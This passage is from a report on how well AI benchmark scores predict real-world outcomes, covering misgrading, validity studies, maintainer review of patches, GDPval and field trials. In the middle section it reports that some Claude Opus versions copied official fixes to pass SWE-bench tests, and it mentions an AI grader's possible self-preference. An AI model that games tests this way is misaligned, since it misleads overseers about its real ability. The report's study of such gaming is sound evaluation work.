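| Tests fail | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Total | 65.5 | 34.5 | 100 |

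The false-negative rate is 24/65.5, or 37%, and the false-positive rate is 8.5/34.5, or 25%. The observed gap is therefore 0.39 times the true gap, so a real difference of 20 points appears as about 8. Putting 24% and 8.5% straight into the formula would give a factor of 0.675 and an expected gap of 13.5 points. The assumed pass rate matters less, because the factor would be 0.38 if 40% of trials passed and 0.34 if 60% did.

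Smaller gaps between scores are harder to distinguish from chance. This kind of misgrading hardly changes a score's random error, so a benchmark that shrinks gaps to 0.39 of their true size needs between six and seven times as many tasks to tell the same two models apart equally well.

VentureBeat reports that the tested models' scores spanned about 30 points on Pro and 70 points on DeepSWE. Multiplying 70 points by 0.39 gives 27, so misgrading alone could produce a difference of this size. But misgrading can't explain the whole difference, because DeepSWE's tasks are also harder for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE. If Pro's tests pass a quarter of all wrong patches, a model that solved nothing would still score 25%, but to reach 39%, Haiku must have correctly solved over a third of Pro's tasks. DeepSWE's official solutions add more than five times as much code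 on average as Pro's.

Accurate grading doesn't distinguish between models once they are similarly capable. By September 2026, the top three models compared in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) scored 74.1%, 73.0% and 72.7% on DeepSWE, a difference of less than two tasks between first and third.

The formula also assumes that the verifier makes the same errors for every model. That assumption failed when models copied fixes. Datacurve's judge found that two versions of Claude Opus had copied the official fix in more than 12% of the reviewed attempts on Pro, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Unequal errors can reverse a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that Cursor also tested, Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% under the usual conditions. After Cursor blocked access to the fixes, Opus 4.6 led by 76.1% to 71.6%.

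## Do benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks?

Repairing a benchmark's tests makes its scores more accurate, but they still may not predict how well models do on other tasks. Researchers can check this with a criterion-validity study, which compares benchmark scores with results on tasks from another source. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), developers seldom validate benchmarks against the real-world outcomes that the scores are supposed to represent.

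### How to run a criterion-validity study

Researchers first choose an outcome that the benchmark's developers did not design, such as the share of customer complaints a model resolves. They should choose it before seeing any results, because if they try enough outcomes, one will match the benchmark by chance. Held-back questions from the same benchmark are a poor substitute because they share its faults. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes judging rankings of AI agents by how well they hold up on new data, calls checking against held-back questions the weakest test. A failure on this test is still serious, even though a pass reveals little.

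The researchers then run the same models on the benchmark and the outside task, and calculate the correlation r between the two sets of results. For n models, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

Interval = tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

The function artanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1, where correlations bunch up, and tanh converts the result back.

A correlation based on only a few models is very uncertain. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a set of tests of how well models judge their own knowledge, reports a correlation of 0.643 with MMLU across eight models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.93, so the true relationship could be anywhere from absent to nearly perfect, and the paper rightly draws no conclusion from it. With 23 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.31 to 0.83.

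### What a benchmark adds to general ability

Even a high, precise correlation can be unimpressive, because models that do well on one task usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and it was still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Researchers therefore also need to measure incremental validity, which is how much a benchmark improves a prediction that already uses general ability. The simplest way is a regression:

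Outcome = β₀ + β₁ · General + β₂ · Benchmark + error

"General" could be a model's average score on unrelated benchmarks. β₂ is the expected change in the outcome when the benchmark score rises by one point and general ability stays the same. Here are invented results for six models:

| Model | General ability | Benchmark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | 24 |
| B | 50 | 44 | 31 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 35 |
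| D | 70 | 72 | 45 |
| E | 80 | 74 | 61 |
| F | 90 | 94 | 74 |

The benchmark's correlation with the outcome is 0.95, but it doesn't improve on a prediction made from general ability alone. Subtracting 20 from general ability predicts every outcome to within five points, and the best value of β₂ is exactly zero. Models C and D do worse on the outcome than their general ability suggests, but their benchmark scores are slightly higher than it suggests. A benchmark that scored them lower than their general ability suggests would have improved the prediction.

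A regression can overfit a small group of models, so a better test is to predict the task performance of models that weren't used to fit it, with and without the benchmark, and compare the errors. The comparison should include any scores already available, because an expensive new benchmark has to improve on what a method like the one in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* can predict from those scores.

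### Commonsense benchmarks and their cleaned versions

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) studied four multiple-choice tests of commonsense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a situation. Social IQA covers people's intentions and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the uses of objects.

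Each of the four benchmarks also has a cleaned version. Researchers removed problematic questions from HellaSwag and Social IQA, and reworded the questions in WinoGrande and Physical IQA. Gevers and Daelemans had helped write WinoWhat, the reworded WinoGrande.

Gevers and Daelemans tested whether benchmark scores predicted performance on eight other tasks that also depend on unstated knowledge. They used 23 open models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each task had between 31 and about 200 questions. In False Beliefs, for example, a model has to reason about a character who is mistaken about something, and in TRIP it has to judge whether a series of physical events makes sense. Other tasks covered sarcasm, emotions, indirect requests, implied meanings and the timing of events. The models also took three control tests, which covered grammar, science, and mathematics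 and logic.

The table shows each benchmark's average rank correlation with accuracy on the eight tasks:

| Benchmark | Original version | Cleaned version |
|---|---|---|
| Physical IQA | 0.379 | 0.373 |
| WinoGrande | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| HellaSwag | 0.340 | 0.335 |
| Social IQA | 0.279 | 0.282 |

Cleaning barely changed how three of the benchmarks ranked the models. WinoWhat ranked them differently from WinoGrande, but was a worse predictor. Its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. Cleaning can still be worthwhile because faulty questions distort scores, but removing them does not show that a benchmark predicts anything better.

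The original benchmarks did not predict performance on outside tasks well either. Their significant positive correlations were mostly with False Beliefs and TRIP, and also with sarcasm when the measure was accuracy. Among 23 models, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on an outside task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 places if the ranking were shuffled at random. The top three models on a benchmark and on an outside task typically had no more than about one model in common.

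After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and the control tests, none of the correlations remained significant. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing, because with so many controls and only 23 models, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant even if it were the only one tested. They applied a stricter standard because they ran many tests.

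They also trained a regression on five families and used it to predict how models in the sixth would perform, repeating this for each family. They measured success by R², the share of the variation among models that the prediction explains. It falls below zero when the prediction is worse than guessing the average for every model. Adding commonsense scores to size and the control tests raised R² from about −0.28 to 0.48 for False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. These are the best results from several combinations of benchmarks, and the False Beliefs gain looks larger because it started so low. Still, the scores clearly helped predict performance in unfamiliar families on these two tests. For sarcasm and emotions, R² stayed below zero whichever benchmarks were included.

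A benchmark's name was a poor guide to which tasks its scores would predict. If Social IQA measures a social skill, it should predict social tasks better than physical ones. But across all the benchmarks and tasks, correlations were weaker when the benchmark and the task had matching subjects than when they didn't.

The models date from 2022 to 2024, and nine of the 23 are Pythia and OPT models, which lack the instruction training that the others received. Some of the correlations may therefore reflect the difference between these nine models and the other 14. Gevers and Daelemans also read each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options, so the models could not reason in writing, which current models usually do.

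Other benchmarks have predicted results elsewhere far better. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues, who tested 16 ImageNet models on other collections of images and found that the models ranked in almost the same order. Those models were still classifying images, whereas the commonsense study tested whether a skill carried over to quite different problems.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

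Leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, and companies consult them when choosing a model. Zhu (2026) investigated in *One Capability or Many?* whether four of these benchmarks measure anything a general score misses. The four are GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ²-Bench (tasks that require software tools), and τ³-Banking (banking procedures).

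Zhu used scores from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations with scores on all four economic benchmarks and eight others. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort.

The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. It uses factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. If there is a separate economic ability, the economic benchmarks should share a factor that the other benchmarks mostly lack. To avoid counting noise as an ability, Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than the corresponding factor in 95% of random datasets of the same size.

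Only one factor passed. It accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks, while the second accounted for less than a single benchmark. Still only one factor passed after Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks were most strongly associated with the same factor. But AA-Omniscience, a general knowledge test, was more strongly associated with that factor than τ²-Bench or τ³-Banking was.

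In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's plain average on those eleven explained 77% of the variation among models, and three factors extracted from them explained 81%. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, using the factors instead of the average reduces the typical error from 9.5 points to 8.7. The mean squared error fell by 0.037 in standardised units (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks but uncertain for τ²-Bench.

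The structural test therefore found no separate economic ability, while the predictive test found that one general score leaves out some information that helps prediction. Both results can hold because the predictive test can detect a small reduction in error, whereas the structural test requires a pattern strong enough to stand out from noise in only 96 configurations. The reduction was not specific to economic benchmarks, as it averaged 0.048 on the eight others.

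The better predictions might not require a second ability. A plain average counts every benchmark equally, while a regression on three factors can give some benchmarks more weight. If a single ability drove all the scores but half of the benchmarks were noisy, a prediction that relied more on the other half would beat the average. The eleven remaining benchmarks also included ones closely related to the hidden benchmark. Zhu predicted Terminal-Bench v2.1 partly from Terminal-Bench Hard, and τ³-Banking partly from τ²-Bench.

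The result also depends on the prediction method. The three factors improved predictions with two linear methods but increased the squared error by 0.18 and 0.23 with two methods based on decision trees. Zhu prefers the linear methods because they were more accurate on these data. Zhu's pre-analysis plan did not specify a method, so this choice came later.

Zhu recommends that developers run both tests on a new benchmark. If it passes both, it measures something distinct. If it passes only the predictive test, it shares finer patterns with existing benchmarks, and if it fails both, it probably repeats what they already measure.

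The right test depends on the decision. A leaderboard operator who wants to call a group of scores "economic ability" needs the structural test. Someone who wants to stop running an expensive benchmark needs the predictive test, and if they plan to drop several, they should hide all of them at once. Zhu did not hide all four economic benchmarks together, so we can't tell from the study whether the other eight could replace them. A company that wants to know which model will do its work best needs results from that work, which neither test uses.

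### Few models, and most of them related

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme case. It compared 160 benchmark scores with the preferences of 2,104 people, who judged more than 13,000 conversations, but it covered only four models, all versions of Meta's Llama 2 that differed mainly in size.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared 160 benchmark scores with 55 human ratings across four models, and most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. But two unrelated rankings of four models are identical one time in 24, so chance alone could produce about 370 perfect matches among the 8,800 pairs. Any two scores that rise steadily with model size will also rank the models identically. Schaeffer and colleagues found three dimensions in the correlations, but the data could not have contained more, because four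 scores can vary in only three independent ways around their average. They caution against reading too much into predictions from so few models.

Adding related models improves a correlation estimate less than adding unrelated ones. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may have the same strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second pattern in benchmark scores after accounting for general ability, and names it after Anthropic's Claude models. In the worst case, 24 models from six families would provide no more information than six models. A correlation of 0.6 would then have a 95% confidence interval of −0.41 to 0.95, instead of the 0.26 to 0.81 expected with 24 independent models.

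One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole families, as Desai and colleagues did with their 31 families. Gevers and Daelemans resampled individual models, so their intervals are probably too narrow, but predicting each family from the other five avoids this problem. Zhu repeated the predictive test with one configuration for each of 89 models and found almost the same improvement, but many of those models come from the same developers.

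Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model that splits each language's features into a part shared by its family and a part specific to that language. In one example, the estimated correlation between two features at the level of individual languages was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. The same approach would suit AI models, but it can't make up for having too few model families.

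### Separating ability from size and age

Controlling for general ability is hard because the measure used as a control may reflect something else. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that factors extracted from benchmark scores often just track model size. Kearns instead used size to help estimate a model's abilities, then used those abilities to explain its scores while allowing for measurement error. This method predicted scores on new benchmarks better than methods that ignored measurement error.

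Developers of leading models rarely publish the models' sizes, so Zhu used release date instead. Date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so correlations between benchmarks are higher when the models tested span a long period. Comparing models released within a few months of each other removes most of this effect, but it leaves fewer models with more similar scores, which makes the correlation less certain. Researchers could offset this by choosing models with similar general scores but very different results on the benchmark in question.

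Subtracting the effect of date also has a drawback, because newer models really are better. If a new training method improves both benchmark scores and performance on an outside task, the adjustment removes part of the relationship the study is meant to find.

### When the outside task is another benchmark

OpenAI built GDPval from tasks supplied by professionals in 44 occupations. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to predict GDPval results with much cheaper tests. They had GPT-5 mini play workers in 43 of these occupations and write requests for help with their tasks. A model judge then compared each tested model's answers with o3-mini's. They estimate that the requests cost less than $1,000 to write, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

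Scores on the cheap test and GDPval for the same occupation had an average rank correlation of 0.67, and in most comparisons the cheap tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. But Wan and colleagues tested only ten models, so the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.67 for one occupation would be about 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over occupations narrows it little because the same ten models are used for each.

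Wan and colleagues also found evidence that the source of the questions affects the ranking. For 20 work activities, they had both model-written questions and real requests from chatbot users, and the two kinds of test had an average correlation of 0.67. Model-written tests of these activities correlated more strongly, at 0.86 on average, with model-written tests of 20 other activities. Rankings thus agreed more when the questions came from the same source than when they covered the same work. Model judges scored both kinds of test, so any bias they have could raise both figures.

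GDPval can serve as an outside task for Wan and colleagues, but Zhu treats it as one of the benchmarks that need validating. If a benchmark and its outside task both use model judges, some of the correlation between their scores may come from the judging. Using a different kind of grader for the outside task, or having experts check a sample of the grades, reduces this risk. Measuring how often finished work is accepted, or running a randomized trial, avoids using a second benchmark.

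### How to read a low correlation

As with agreement between benchmarks, noise alone can produce a low correlation. The smallest task in the commonsense study, a test of emotions, had 31 questions. If a model can answer half of all such questions, luck gives its score a standard deviation of 9 points. If the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, even a benchmark that measured those abilities perfectly would have an expected correlation of only 0.74 with the task. Running the outside task on more questions, or at least estimating its reliability, shows how high the correlation could have been.

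The benchmark and the outside task may also measure different things that are both worth measuring. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends checking that independently built tests of the same ability correlate strongly, but tests of a broad concept may not. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs. The signs need not correlate with one another, and a low correlation between two of them would not make either a bad measure.

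A low correlation is most informative when researchers have predicted how high it should be. *The Metacognitive Probe* also tested 69 people on its tasks, and expected scores to rise with education, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.30. The result was −0.07, with an interval of −0.24 to 0.10. Unlike the comparison with MMLU across eight models, this rules out the predicted relationship, at least for people like the 69 who took part. The correlation can't show whether the tasks fail to measure self-knowledge or education is a poor sign of it.

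## Comparing scores with expert acceptance and field trials

Software projects already have maintainers who read each proposed change and either merge it (add it to the project's official code) or ask for corrections. If a benchmark's tests measure what maintainers want, maintainers should accept most of the patches that pass.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked this for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, who could judge 95 of its 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 patches from GPT-5 and four Claude models, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

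METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. It also mixed in 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had merged long before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Most of the rejected ones can't have been far off, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore treats 68% as full marks:

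Adjusted acceptance = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance is 50%. Adjusted acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts, but that the maintainers would merge only about 21% of their patches. So the maintainers accepted about 37% of the patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches.

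The adjustment adds some uncertainty that METR's error figures leave out. With only 47 human patches, the true human acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their own projects. That would raise the acceptance rate and make the gap look too large, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

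METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require, and this helped the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, although OpenAI has found tests in this benchmark that reject good code. In a small check of failing patches from 27 tasks, the maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one task, so this assumption probably makes little difference.

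The maintainers gave different reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so their passing results were false positives. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. For those, the test result was correct, but it did not show that the patch was ready to use.

The choice of measure also affects how the models rank. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of success on it:

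| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but level with the oldest model on maintainers' decisions. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. The two measures rank only six of the ten pairs of models in the same order. The estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, so this is weak evidence about any particular pair. Overall, though, the disagreement suggests that maintainers consider qualities the tests don't measure and don't just apply a stricter standard to the same ones.

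METR's study can't show whether newer models have closed the gap. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The code changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human patches. An earlier METR comparison covered changes averaging more than 500 lines, but it had only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

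### Turning maintainers' standards into a score

The coding company Cognition had maintainers write down their standards in advance instead of asking them to review every new model's patches, which would be slow. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark, released in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

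Every task has a list of criteria with different weights. Some are blockers, meaning faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch. The score for one attempt works like this:

Score = B · Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

B is 1 if the patch meets every blocker and 0 otherwise. Each criterion i has a weight w_i, and c_i is 1 if the patch meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. A patch that meets every blocker and earns 70 of 100 points scores 70%, while one that earns 90 points but misses a blocker scores zero. The average score is therefore not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. If a model produces acceptable patches for half the tasks and each earns 90%, its average is 45%.

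Maintainers write the criteria, but programs and models apply them. Software tests check whether the patch works, and other programs check that it builds and changes only the files it should. Another check runs the model's new tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on the broken code hasn't detected the problem. A model judge grades qualities such as readability. Another tool uses a model to adapt the tests to each patch, so that a working solution doesn't fail just because it uses a different function name.

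One of the tasks asks for a new function that prints warning messages. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, so the patch would pass a software test that checked only the output. But the patch misses a blocker, because if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines will still go to the old place.

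To check the grading, each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a good solution that differed from the official one, to see whether the criteria would reject it. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looked for ways to cheat. The author then wrote four solutions of different quality to confirm that their scores spread out properly. Finally, Cognition's researchers reviewed every task and solved some of them.

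Lu and colleagues say that these checks made FrontierCode 81% better than its rivals, but they describe this figure in one place as the reduction in false positives compared with SWE-bench Pro and in another as the reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. They also don't report how FrontierCode's verdicts compare with maintainers' own decisions on the same patches, which is the most relevant comparison. To make this comparison, a second maintainer from each project could accept or reject a sample of patches without seeing the criteria. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so two maintainers may well disagree about what should be a blocker.

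Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers than those in the first version. Its official solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug that also exists in a similar part of the code, the model should fix it in both places.

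In 80% of the new tasks, the official solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security vulnerability. Fixing such faults makes the official solutions more dependable, but FrontierCode's standard may be higher than the projects' own, so a patch that scores zero might still have been good enough to merge.

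The results at release, with each model at its best reasoning setting, were:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Points below its score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 |

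Cognition has a commercial interest in these scores because SWE-2 is its own model. When Cognition launched SWE-2 in September, it advertised that the model came within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at a much lower cost. On the new version, SWE-2 drops from third to sixth of the eight models. A company can fit a model to its own benchmark without training on the tasks, by keeping the versions that score best. But SWE-2 may have dropped because it is weaker on harder work. It beat GPT-6 Astra by 92.8% to 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but lost by 27.3% to 57.9% on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.

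Outsiders can't easily investigate this because Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private to prevent contamination. That also prevents the kind of independent audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page isn't an independent check, since it takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard.

### Experts comparing finished work

Professionals supply the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval and grade the results. The tasks ask for work such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing, and take an experienced professional seven hours on average. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Experts in the same occupation read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, one of them by a human professional.

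Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model properly could require about 2,000 hours of expert time.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best: the experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. With only 220 tasks in the sample, this figure has a margin of error of up to about 7 points. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how current models compare with professionals.

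To make grading cheaper, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5 and measured how often it agreed with the experts:

Agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

H is an expert's verdict and A is the grader's. Each is 1 if the model's work is judged better, 0 if the professional's is judged better, and 0.5 for a tie. If the expert prefers the model's work and the grader declares a tie, the agreement is 0.5. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

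The 5-point difference is larger than it looks, because tossing a coin to choose the better piece would give 50% agreement on average. The grader scored 15.7 points above that and the experts 20.8, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement that experts reach beyond chance.

An AI grader's mistakes are also harder to remove than experts' mistakes, because averaging many verdicts cancels differences in experts' personal taste but not a grader's consistent preference. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models, and they suggest self-preference as a reason. The grader is so least dependable for the comparison its developer may care about most. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably.

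GDPval also leaves out part of the job. Each request includes all the necessary background, and the model doesn't have to ask questions or respond to a client's objections. In one of OpenAI's experiments, GDPval results got worse when the request had less context. But telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully raised its win rate by 5 points, so a fixed test can also underestimate what a skilled user would get from a model.

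### Developers with and without AI

Acceptable work can still take more time than it saves, because someone has to write the request, read the result and correct it. A randomised trial can measure the total effect on time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), researchers at METR asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they regularly worked on. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their working time, including time spent on reviewers' requests.

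The main result is the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

If tasks take 90 minutes with AI and 120 without, S is −25%. The developers expected S to be −24%, and after the trial they thought it had been −20%. In fact it was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI had made them slower although they believed it had helped, so their impressions were a poor substitute for timing the work.

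The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the developers mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. According to METR, leading models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. In two other experiments, which used artificial programming tasks, AI had made people 21% and 56% faster.

The setting explains some of the difference. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which contained about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers already knew much of what a model would have to work out. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many specific to this kind of work. They do not claim that AI slows developers in general.

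METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval for the change in time: −38% to +9%) and the new developers 4% less (−15% to +9%).

METR considers both estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned with AI prohibited. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept the restriction.

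Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes 50 hours of unchanged work and one task that shrinks from ten hours to five, a saving of 8%. For this reason, METR thinks the real benefit in early 2026 was probably larger than its estimates, but it can't tell how much larger.

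### Counting code and counting releases

Other field studies have counted developers' output instead of timing their work. Becker and colleagues cite three that found increases of 14% to 51% with AI, measured in lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (changes proposed to a project).

Such counts are hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who use AI may split the same work into more pull requests or write longer code that does the same thing. Both are more likely if management sets the number of pull requests as a target. The METR trial reduced this problem by having developers define each task before random assignment.

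Even a large and real improvement in coding may produce few extra releases of finished software. Suppose writing code takes a share c of the work behind each release, and AI makes that part k times as fast without changing the rest. Releases then become more frequent by this factor:

Increase in releases = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

If c is 0.4 and k is 3, the formula gives 1.36. AI that triples coding speed would then produce only 36% more releases, because planning, review, testing and other work take up the remaining 60% of the effort. The number of people who use the software depends even less directly on the model's ability, since it depends on whether they want more software.

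### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology benchmarks matter for decisions about safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By then, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting.

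Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models helped people in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to have internet access only and 77 to have internet access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks and used versions without the usual safety filters. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that stood in for the stages of a virology project. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

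The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was this imprecise because the work was much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it does not show that AI made no difference.

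Other results suggest a modest benefit. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with AI also had more people reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A combined analysis of all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

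Models that beat experts on tests helped novices so little partly because experts write the test questions. A benchmark question already contains the relevant facts and the right technical terms, whereas a novice has to notice what has gone wrong and describe it. Novices are also less able to recognise a bad answer, and the models gave many wrong details on one of the tasks. Some of the work depends on technique that is easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

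The trial and the benchmarks also use different comparisons. A benchmark compares a model's answers with an expert's, but the trial measured how much the model helped beyond what the internet already offered. If a novice can find the same information with a search engine, a model can score very highly and add little. A knowledge test is good evidence that a model can supply correct information when someone asks the right question. Predicting how much the model will help a novice also requires knowing what else the novice can consult and which parts of the job take more than information.

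None of this is strong reassurance about later models. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since models, software tools and users' skills have continued to improve.

### When a score and an outcome disagree

A benchmark score can be accurate even when the model brings no benefit at work. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With AI, it takes 15 minutes to write the request and wait, then 20 minutes to review the patch. If the patch is bad, the developer throws it away and does the task by hand. If p is the share of good patches, the average time in minutes is:

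T = 35 + 60(1 − p)

With a model that succeeds half the time, a developer takes 65 minutes on average, 8% longer than without it. The developer breaks even at a success rate of 58% and saves 12% of the time at 70%. If reviewing a patch took 5 minutes instead of 20, the model with a 50% success rate would save 17%. A model with the same score can therefore slow developers down in one workplace and save them time in another.

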